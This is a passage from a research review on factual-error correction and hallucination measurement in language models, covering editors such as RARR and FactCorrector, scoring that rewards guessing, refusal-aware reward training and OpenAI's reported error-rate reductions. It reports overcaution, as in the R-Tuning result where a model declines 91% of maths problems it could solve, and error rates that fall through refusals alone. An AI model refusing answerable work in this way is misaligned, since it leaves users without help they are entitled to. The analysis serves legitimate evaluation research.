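The researchers tested this on 100 statements that came with both supporting and conflicting passages. All the statements were assumed to be true, so an ideal editor would have left them all unchanged. The table shows how often a language model judged that the edited statement still meant the same as the original. RAC is an earlier editor that corrects each claim using only the passages found for that claim.

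| Editor | Mixtral 8x22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Granite 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | 87% | 60% | 78% |
| RAC | 87% | 77% | 73% |
| Model using only its own knowledge | 30% | 17% | 17% |

FactCorrector changed the meaning of 13% to 40% of statements that needed no correction, though some of these changes may only have added or dropped a detail. Averaged over the three models, RAC preserved meaning slightly more often (79%, compared with 75%), so weighing all the passages together showed no clear benefit by this measure. On measures of shared wording, FactCorrector did better than RAC with Mixtral and Granite.

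An editor can also search again when its sources disagree. In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as proofreaders of professional Chinese texts on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. One of their systems, an agent, lists the points to check, works through them one by one, and can run a new search at any stage. In one text, two search results supported a government figure of 136 and a third gave 123. The agent searched again, worked out which source was outdated, and left the correct figure in place. This single example doesn't show how often the agent resolves such conflicts.

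### Corrected facts and uncorrected conclusions

According to another of RARR's test passages, Homer Simpson has five fingers and two hands, so he needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four, based on an article it found, but left the conclusion unchanged. The edit improved attribution but made the argument contradict itself, because a character with four fingers on each hand can't count to five on one hand.

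Searching for each claim separately can't easily catch this kind of mistake. Few web pages discuss whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, so an editor has to work out the conclusion again from the corrected facts. Gao and colleagues suggest a further round of editing to make the text coherent. FactCorrector's rewriting step might do some of this, because the model receives the whole answer with all the corrections.

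The published scores give little evidence of whether a passage's conclusion still follows after editing. FactCorrector's automatic scores assess each claim separately. The main results for PURR and FIDES include reasoning passages from StrategyQA, but they measure only attribution. With GPT-3.5, for example, FIDES's edits raised attribution on those passages from 47.9% to 49.0%.

Kai and colleagues found that models often correct an obvious mistake but miss a deeper one nearby. In one medical text, the diagnosis was a misspelling of "urethritis". Models often fixed the spelling but kept the diagnosis, even though the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. When given search results, GLM-4.7 corrected 78% of the errors in texts with only factual errors and 72% in texts with only language errors, but 66% in texts with both.

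A model made more unnecessary changes when it corrected the language first and the facts second than when it corrected both at once. The first stage also altered sentences, so the second sometimes found the right evidence but couldn't match its correction to the new wording. RARR also edits in sequence, so it could have similar trouble when one edit changes words that a later one depends on.

### Claims that no source settles

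RARR usually keeps claims that its searches can't confirm or refute, including invented ones. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, argue that the remedy should depend on the type of error. They define six types, shown here with the paper's examples about the footballer Lionel Messi.

| Type | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
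| Wrong entity | He was born on 12 June 1987 (the correct date is 24 June) | Replace the detail |
| Wrong relation | He acquired the club PSG (PSG acquired him) | Replace the verb |
| Contradicted sentence | He was never captain of Argentina | Delete |
| Invention | He is known for his airplane kick | Delete |
| Opinion | He is the best player in the world | Delete |
| Unverifiable | He enjoys singing to his family | Delete or mark as unverifiable |

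Twenty students used these categories to label 600 answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, with two students checking each answer. Wrong entities made up 48.3% of the errors and wrong relations only a few percent. The remaining errors, nearly half of the total, called for deletion. The categories are hard to apply. Agreement between the students was 75.1% on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on its exact type.

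The researchers then trained an editor called FAVA on about 35,000 passages, most of them adapted from Wikipedia. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had inserted errors of each type into these passages. FAVA takes an answer and retrieved passages, and returns the answer with each suspected error marked, labelled by type and, where possible, corrected, so a user can see every proposed change and reject the bad ones.

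FAVA's edits raised FActScore by 4.4 points for answers from Alpaca 7B, 9.3 for Alpaca 13B and 3.3 for ChatGPT. Deleting an error also raises FActScore, so these gains don't show how many errors FAVA replaced with correct information. Editing was scored only by the change in FActScore, with no separate count of correct claims that the edits made wrong. Detection was scored more strictly, because marking a correct sentence as wrong lowered the score.

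Newer models are still better at detecting an error than at classifying it. *FRED* (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on FAVA's dataset. It scored 89.7 out of 100 for detecting errors but 67.2 for identifying wrong entities. A small fine-tuned model, Phi-4, did better on every error type. If the edit depends on the label, a wrong label can lead an editor to delete a sentence that needed only a new date.

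FactCorrector also removes claims it can't settle, and its rule for accepting a new version favours deletion. In the first Ostrey Viaduct example, deleting the true but unsupported claim about the harbour would raise precision from 7/10 (0.70) to 7/9 (0.78), so FactCorrector would accept the shorter answer.

### The cost of checking every claim

RARR's costs rise with each question it checks. FactCorrector's rise faster, because it compares every claim with every passage. If each of n claims brings in k new passages, the number of comparisons is

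n × kn = kn².

With three passages per claim, an answer with ten claims needs 300 comparisons and one with twenty claims needs 1,200. Voting also adds processing time. *Mask-to-Correct+* took 37.5 hours to process the FEVER claims, compared with 10.2 hours using one search method, and gained about a third of a point in SARI.

Training a smaller model can reduce the time and computation that editing takes. PURR uses one T5-large model to write the search questions and another to edit the text, and Chen, Pasupat and colleagues report that it runs orders of magnitude faster than RARR. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model that corrects an answer in a single call. Its training data came from VELI5, a set of 17,522 answers to Reddit questions. People wrote half of the answers, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. FactCorrector wrote the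 corrections, so the smaller model may have learned to make the same unnecessary changes.

The check that needs the fewest resources uses no search. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) has a model draft an answer, list questions that would test it, answer those questions, and revise the draft where the two disagree. For example, a draft might say that the Ostrey Viaduct opened in 1874, but when asked only for the opening year, the model might answer 1872. This can catch a slip about something the model knows, but a model that learned the wrong date will probably repeat it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can confirm wrong answers for this reason, especially in specialized fields such as engineering. FactTune's confidence scores,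 described earlier, have the same weakness.

*CRITIC* (2023) has the model check its answer with outside tools, such as a search engine, then write a critique and revise the answer. The model repeats these steps until it finds no fault or reaches a set number of rounds. Like Chain-of-Verification, the method works through prompts, without extra training.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared CRITIC with FactCorrector, RAC and a simple prompt asking a model to correct an answer from its own knowledge. The prompt resembles Chain-of-Verification but skips the separate questions. The table gives the lowest and highest relative gain in precision across four models, calculated as

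gain = 2 × (after − before)/(after + before).

| Editor | VELI5 | Biographies | History answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 0.21 to 0.32 | −0.28 to 0.27 | −0.49 to 0.00 |
| CRITIC | −0.04 to 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.37 | −0.13 to −0.03 |
| RAC | 0.13 to 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.51 | −0.06 to 0.12 |
| FactCorrector | 0.27 to 0.36 | 0.26 to 0.46 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

Using only the model's own knowledge worked fairly well on VELI5, perhaps because the models' training data included similar Reddit discussions. It was much less reliable on biographies. CRITIC did better there, but these models often failed to follow its instructions. CRITIC also preserved the meaning of only 20% to 41% of the 100 true statements in the earlier test.

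The history answers typically had precision above 89% before editing, so there were few errors to fix. CRITIC lowered precision with every model. FactCorrector never did, but a loss was very unlikely to appear because FactCorrector discards any new version that scores lower on its own checker, and the researchers used the same checker to calculate the gains in the table.

### Edits to text that was already right

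Gao and colleagues report that when texts from Natural Questions already had nearly perfect attribution, RARR left 90% of them unchanged. It edited the other 10%, though some of those edits may have been harmless.

Chen, Pasupat and colleagues looked for harm more directly by counting bad edits, which lowered attribution by more than 10 points, and unnecessary edits, which did so to a text that had scored above 90%. PURR made no unnecessary edits to the 150 texts from Natural Questions, while RARR sometimes lowered attribution by editing too much. These counts can still miss an edit that changes a true claim to match a mistaken page, because attribution might stay the same or rise.

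Yan and colleagues report a rate of "abnormal" editing for each model they used as an editor: 43.75% for GPT-3.5, 35% for Gemini and Llama 2, and 20% for Llama 3. These rates seem to be the share of experimental set-ups in which a score fell after editing, rather than the share of edits that were wrong. The choice of editing model therefore seems to matter, but users can't predict from these rates how many correct claims they would lose.

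Of the 3,882 FEVER test claims, 1,593 were already correct, so *Mask-to-Correct+* could have counted how often its system wrongly changed a correct claim. Instead, it reports a single score for correct and incorrect claims together. In one variant, a model first judged whether each claim was wrong, and the system edited only the claims judged wrong. With Qwen2.5 and the best search method, this check lowered SARI on FEVER from 50.4 to 49.8. The check may have prevented some bad edits while also letting errors through, but the combined score can't separate the two effects.

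Preserving a claim's original wording can also preserve its errors. *Mask-to-Correct+* scores each candidate on how well the evidence supports it and how much it overlaps with the original claim. The table shows what happens when these two criteria have equal weight, using a claim that wrongly called *The Giver* a TV show.

| Candidate | Support | Overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Giver* is a TV show | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
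| *The Giver* is a film | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.882 |

The system kept the false version because it matched the original exactly. The model that measured support also contributed to the mistake by scoring the false sentence 0.975.

Kai and colleagues included paragraphs with no known errors, so every edit to them was either unnecessary or a matter of taste. The table gives the number of edits per 100 characters.

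| Model | Prompt only | With search results | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

At these rates, DeepSeek with search results would make about five edits to a clean paragraph of the dataset's average length, 466 characters, and the GLM agent would make fewer than one. The table shows that giving a model search results can make it edit correct text more often. It doesn't show how often the models damaged facts, because many of the edits changed only style, often on the grounds that the new wording was "more formal".

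Kai and colleagues think the agent made fewer unnecessary edits because it had to list specific problems before changing anything. But with GLM-4.7, this caution made the agent do worse on texts with only factual errors. It corrected 67% of the errors, and 43% of its edits were right, compared with 78% and 53% for the simpler system with search results. For both measures, an edit counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference correction, so some valid alternatives are scored as mistakes.

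### When editing does more harm than good

The most direct evidence of damage to correct claims comes from a small study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. People reviewed FactCorrector's edits to 30 answers from VELI5. The answers averaged 2.30 wrong claims and 4.40 correct ones each. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims. It preserved 60.9% of the correct ones and failed to preserve 27.7%. The remaining 11.4% were partly preserved or had invalid labels.

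Multiplying these rates by the average numbers of claims gives approximate totals per answer:

- Wrong claims fixed: 2.30 × 0.674 = 1.55
- Correct claims lost: 4.40 × 0.277 = 1.22

Editing therefore produced a net gain of about a third of a claim per answer. If the remaining 11.4% also count as lost, the losses rise to 1.72 claims per answer and editing did more harm than good. The automatic scores look much better, with average precision on VELI5 rising from 71% to 92% across the four models. But as the harbour example showed, precision can miss much of the loss.

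The balance depends on how many errors the text had to begin with. Let e be the share of claims that are wrong, f the share of wrong claims that the editor fixes, and d the share of correct claims that it deletes or makes false. Editing leaves the answer with fewer true claims than before if

(1 − e)d > ef,

which is the same as

e < d/(d + f).

With the study's rates, the threshold is 0.277/(0.277 + 0.674), or about 29%. The answers in the study were just above it, with 34% of their claims wrong. The original viaduct answer, with two false claims out of ten, is below it. The table shows the average result if FactCorrector's rates applied to that answer.

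| Version | True claims | False claims | Claim-level error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Edited, with every lost claim deleted | 7.1 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Edited, with every lost claim made false | 7.1 | 2.9 | 29% |

Both edited versions give the user fewer true claims. If the editor deletes the lost claims, the error rate still falls by more than half, so reporting only the error rate would make the edit look like a clear success.

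The more accurate a model is, the smaller the share of its correct claims an editor can spoil without doing net harm. In the ChatGPT comparison described earlier, 9.6% of gpt-5-main's claims were wrong. At that rate, an editor that performed as FactCorrector did would spoil nearly four correct claims for each error it fixed. To avoid a net loss while still fixing 67.4% of the errors, it would have to spoil fewer than about 7% of the correct claims.

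VELI5 deliberately includes many bad answers, so an editor might spoil fewer claims in cleaner text. The Chinese proofreading results are mixed. DeepSeek with search results made 0.93 edits per 100 characters in texts with factual errors and 1.09 in texts without them, while the DeepSeek agent made 0.65 and 0.39, respectively.

The threshold also depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. If losing a correct claim is half as bad as leaving an error in place, the threshold for FactCorrector falls from 29% to 17%. That weighting may be reasonable when the editor mostly deletes minor details, but replacing a correct drug dose with a wrong one could outweigh several successful corrections.

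## Lower error rates through refusals and shorter answers

An error rate can fall because an editor deletes claims or because the model makes fewer of them. Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers everything and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B answers only 50, with 35 right and 15 wrong. B makes 75% fewer errors than A but also gives five fewer right answers. The table shows scores for both models on several measures, along with the two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA.

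| Measure | Model A | Model B | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined (%) | 40 / 60 / 0 | 35 / 15 / 50 | 24 / 75 / 1 | 22 / 26 / 52 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 40% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 40% | 70% | 24% | 46% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't right | 100% | 23% | 99% | 33% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −20 | 20 | −51 | −4 |
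| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −140 | −10 | −201 | −56 |

A ranks ahead of B only on plain accuracy. If each wrong answer loses L points, A scores 40 − 60L and B scores 35 − 15L, so B wins whenever L is above 1/9. Suppose B would give the same answers as A but withholds half of them. Five of the 50 withheld answers would have been right and 45 wrong, so B avoids nine errors for every right answer it gives up. For the two OpenAI models, the break-even penalty is only about 0.04 points per wrong answer.

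A model that refused every question would score zero, which is higher than all four models score when each wrong answer loses 3 points. Accuracy on attempted questions has a similar weakness, since a model that answers one question correctly and refuses the other 99 scores 100%.

### The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the fourth measure in the table as the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual questions. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the rate is the share it answers wrongly. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 1% of its answers were wrong.

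The rate can rise even when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 30 errors out of the 60 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. If it then answers ten of the declined questions correctly, the rate becomes 30/50, or 60%, although the model still makes 30 errors.

With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the rate fell from 88% to 38% while accuracy rose by two percentage points. How many fewer wrong answers users see depends on accuracy. If accuracy rose from 40% to 42%, for example, wrong answers fell from 53% of all questions to 22%, and responses that were neither right nor wrong, mainly refusals, rose from 7% to 36%. Whatever the starting accuracy, the gain in right answers can account for only two points of the fall in wrong ones. The rest must come from the model declining to answer more often. That may well be an improvement, but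 the model didn't learn the answers to most of the questions it used to get wrong.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing, and they support this with a survey of ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower on its scale than an answer that contains a hallucination.

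They don't think another specialized hallucination test would help much, because hundreds of other tests would still reward guessing. Instead, they want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

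p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. A threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy.

Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Hallucination tests have done so too, but usually without stating the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can be best when the penalty is hidden, because the size of the penalty determines how often a model should decline to answer. If the prompt states the penalty, a model can adjust how often it declines.

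Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the choice of score affects a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and declines to answer otherwise. The table shows results for prompts with no information about scoring. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the two published scores.

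| Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for every model because roughly a fifth to a third of the answers it withheld would have been right. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore have a reason not to use it. When wrong answers carried a one-point penalty, however, every model scored higher with the safeguard.

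When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the safeguard, because the researchers used a different procedure there, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never declines. The models were also overconfident when told the rule. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

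Kalai and colleagues also report that GPT-5-mini, which scores slightly below o4-mini on ordinary accuracy, scored above it when the prompt stated how errors and refusals would be scored. Its lower accuracy was therefore at least partly due to caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

### Objections to confidence thresholds

In the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that having ChatGPT say "I don't know" when it is unsure would spoil the product. Xing considers what would happen if it gave that answer to 30% of queries, which Xing calls a conservative estimate based on the 2025 preprint. Xing adds that companies have little commercial reason to change, because judging confidence takes more computation than guessing and users want confident answers.

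The point about incentives is reasonable, but there is little evidence for the 30% figure. The preprint's analysis concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, and people ask chatbots about many other things. Kalai and colleagues also want to change how tests score models, which wouldn't require a company to set a high threshold in its products.

A more serious difficulty is that users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and still guess the rest of the time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on prompts, half of which invited it to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without the invitation, its score on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They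 recommend putting the invitation in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that the right penalty depends on the situation. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than overstating how much weight a lift can carry. Sorting every response into right, wrong or declined also leaves no category for partial answers or hedged ones such as "I would guess".

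### Rewards with three outcomes

The same arithmetic applies to training. If a right answer earns r, a refusal earns d and a wrong answer earns w, then answering has the higher expected reward only when

p > (d − w)/(r − w).

If a reward treats refusals like wrong answers, a model does better by guessing than by refusing whenever it has any chance of being right. Under KnowRL's reward, answering was better only when the chance of being right was above two-thirds, which it almost never was for weak models.

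*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. This sets the threshold at 50%, since answering scores higher on average than refusing only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The model is trained with GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for its group. If a group contains only refusals and wrong answers, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all −1 and training favours none of them, whereas the three-way reward favours the refusals. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, the group's average is above zero, so training discourages refusing.

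The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell gives the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers.

| Training | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0.0 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |

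With documents, the three-way reward lowered wrong answers by 24 points. About 8 of those points correspond to extra right answers and 16 to extra refusals. Without documents, the whole reduction came from refusals, and right answers fell slightly. Training seems to have helped the model find answers in the documents, but it couldn't supply facts the model had never learned.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing. The threshold in the second column follows from the formula above.

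| Reward for refusing | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but their main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the same rule they used to train that version. The best reward depends on the use. If each wrong answer instead subtracted 3 points, the version in the last row would score highest, at 3.1, compared with −1.6 for the middle one.

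Some methods make models decline many questions they could have answered. R-Tuning changes the target answer to "I don't know" for training questions that a model can't answer, then fine-tunes the model on them. In their version, Wei and colleagues counted a question as unknown if the model failed it in all 256 attempts. After this training on CRAG, the model declined 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got 2% right. Before the training, it had solved 83%. The model trained with TruthRL declined 3% and solved 85%.

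### How training can remove refusals

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards only right answers. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this affects a model's responses to unanswerable questions. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", there isn't enough information, but a model after standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

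After that training, all four models tested declined at most 2% of the altered problems. On factual questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located, they declined between 1% and 16%. In TruthRL, the right-or-wrong reward also eliminated nearly all refusals. The cause seems to be a reward that gives no credit for declining, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones and rewarded the models for declining those. After this training, the three larger models declined 73% to 90% of the altered test problems and 70% to 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined only 1% of the altered problems. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics fell by up to 5 points on four tests and by 3 to 10 points on a fifth, which has only 40 questions.

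All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so these results don't rule out that the models also started declining factual questions they could answer. When the researchers checked a sample of the training data, they judged 87% of o3-mini's alterations correct. Any altered problem that still had an answer would have taught the model to decline a question it could solve.

### Saying less in long answers

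A model can decline to answer a short question, and in a long answer it can also leave out individual claims. Wang and colleagues gave long answers a reward of 1 if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with smaller deductions for bad formatting and too little detail. One version checked only the final answer, while the other also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 100 questions from FActScore. The last two columns are calculated from the claim counts and precision.

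| Version | Answers without errors | Claims per answer | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Final answer checked | 44.0% | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Reasoning summary also checked | 44.2% | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 |

The trained models declined about 30% of these questions. Each refusal counts as an error-free answer, so refusals make up most of the 44%. The two trained models had almost the same share of error-free answers, but one gave fewer supported claims than the untrained model and the other gave more.

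The researchers tried to prevent short answers by rewarding the model for making more claims, but its answers grew longer and less accurate. They also tried rewarding answers that a language model rated as more informative than the untrained model's, but this didn't noticeably increase the number of claims.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a more selective method called calibration-aware generation. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. The method trains a reasoning model to label each of its steps as reliable or unreliable, then answer using mainly the reliable ones. VeriScore supplies the labels for the training examples, and GPT-5 rewrites the original answers to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step. In a sample, this rewriting raised precision from 68% to 80%.

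On five benchmarks, this method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K from 61.5 to 71.8. Training the same model to decline whole questions when unsure lowered the average to 24.2, because a declined question scores zero even if the model knew part of the answer. Qwen3 models trained with the method wrote answers 56% to 63% shorter. Their higher F1@K shows that most of the cuts were appropriate, but F1@K gives no credit for supported claims beyond K, so it can't show whether the longest answers lost useful detail.

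Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, have the model attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each claim and drop claims below a cut-off. During the last stage of training, each supported claim adds 0.4 to the answer's score and each unsupported one subtracts 0.6, provided the answer meets requirements such as relevance. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be right. This applies Kalai's threshold to single claims. Precision on biographies rose from 45.7% for the original model to 65.9%. On a benchmark with lists of expected facts, Liu and Wang report that the model included about as many of those facts as before.

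Neither method specifies what an answer should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, wrote a checklist for every question, with required and optional points. An answer's coverage C is 0.8 times the share of required points it includes. Once it includes them all, optional points can raise C to 1. The full reward is

0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R,

where G is 1 if no sentence is unsupported and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The table compares this with rewarding G or C alone, again for Qwen3-4B.

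| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only (G) | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only (C) | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Full reward | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers omitted more of what the question called for. The full reward improved both support and coverage, though almost three-quarters of the answers still contained an unsupported sentence. With a second model, a version of Llama 8B, the full reward raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 0.364 to 0.461.

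The full reward still encourages caution until an answer contains its first unsupported sentence. Suppose a question about the Ostrey Viaduct has four required points and the answer has no errors so far. Another correct point raises the reward by 0.08, while an unsupported sentence lowers it by 0.5. Ignoring the judge's preference, adding the point raises the expected reward only if the model is more than about 86% sure of it. After one unsupported sentence, G is already zero, so further errors carry no penalty and the model has no incentive to avoid them.

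### When declining is better for the user

Declining to answer is clearly right when a question has no answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models were given the names of 200 invented microbe species and asked how much they knew about each. The prompt allowed "NA" for unknown species. The share of species for which a model reported some knowledge ranged from 0.5% to 92%.

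The best model was gpt-5-nano, which did slightly better than the larger gpt-5. Kalai and colleagues suggest one reason a smaller model can do better. A model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to determine whether it is enough to answer. But the worst model in the microbe test was also small, so limited knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer.

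If a question does have an answer, whether the model should answer or refuse depends on what the user will do with the answer. Suppose a model is 60% sure that the Ostrey Viaduct opened in 1872. Answering is worthwhile if a wrong date would do less than 1.5 times as much harm as the right date would do good. That is probably true for someone who is just curious, but not for someone about to have the date carved on a plaque. A refusal also does less harm if the user can easily look up the answer, and more if the user would otherwise rely on a worse guess.

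The model usually lacks this information. It could instead give the date and its confidence, and let the user decide whether that is good enough. Liu and Wang's system does this by printing its confidence beside each claim it keeps. These scores aren't yet very informative. Given one correct and one incorrect claim from a biography, the system gives the correct one the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 69% for the original model and 50% for chance.

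## Error rates reported for deployed assistants

Most of the experiments described so far used fairly small models and tested them on biographies or short factual questions. ChatGPT answers about a billion people a week on almost any subject. OpenAI tests its new models for factual errors, partly on real conversations, and publishes the results in system cards, the technical reports released with the models. These tests resemble everyday use more closely than biographies do, but OpenAI chooses the prompts and grades the answers itself.

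### How OpenAI measures errors

In the system card for its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes three sets of prompts:

- **Fact-heavy.** The main set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts.
- **User-flagged.** These are conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users of earlier models reported a factual error.
- **High-stakes.** These are difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

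Each model responds to the prompts, and a grading model with web access checks the responses for factual errors. OpenAI reports claim-level and response-level error rates. The grading model presumably makes mistakes too, as Amatya and colleagues found VeriScore did.

User flags are a form of human feedback, but unlike the ratings in RLHF, they serve here to select conversations for the test set. The grading model then judges the new response. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also uses the flags to measure how often the new model repeats the specific error that the user reported. Suppose a user reported that ChatGPT had given 1874 as the opening year of the Ostrey Viaduct. A new response that gives the correct year, 1872, but the wrong height doesn't repeat the flagged error. Neither does a response that leaves out the date, so a fall in repeated errors doesn't prove that the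 model now gives the right answer.

Users can only flag errors they notice. Hosking's crowdworkers missed most factual errors, especially in assertive responses, and people often ask ChatGPT about subjects they know little about. A conversation whose errors go unnoticed or unreported never enters the set. The fact-heavy prompts don't depend on flags, so they can reveal errors of the kind that users overlook. But three OpenAI documents cover only flagged conversations in their hallucination sections: the system card for GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which is about GPT-6.1 Terra.

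Testing on prompts that earlier models got wrong can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, with four errors in common. On a test of the first model's ten errors, the first model would get all ten wrong and the second only four. The second would appear to make 60% fewer errors, even though the two models are equally accurate. The August results show little sign of such a large effect, since both new models improved about as much on the fact-heavy prompts as on the flagged conversations.

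OpenAI chose hard prompts for its tests, so the error rates don't measure how often the models err in ordinary use, and the relative reductions may not carry over either. Suppose 2% of everyday prompts are as hard as the test prompts, and a new model lowers the error rate on those from 50% to 20% but leaves it at 5% on the rest. The overall rate then falls from 5.9% to 5.3%, a relative reduction of about 10%, compared with 60% on the hard prompts.

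### Reported reductions in 2026

In August, GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT for free users, and GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it for paying subscribers. Luna's error rates were over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on high-stakes prompts, but about 30% lower on the other two sets. Sol's were about 60% lower on all three.

OpenAI's announcement, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), gives figures only for financial, medical and legal prompts. On those, responses with at least one error were 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol. Luna's improvement on the fact-heavy prompts was about half as large, so anyone who read only the announcement would overestimate it.

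The table adds results for other models. The GPT-5.5 figures come from Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of published claims. The GPT-6 Sol result comes from Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026).

| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Reported reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% |
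| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy and user-flagged | About 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | About 60% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | About half |

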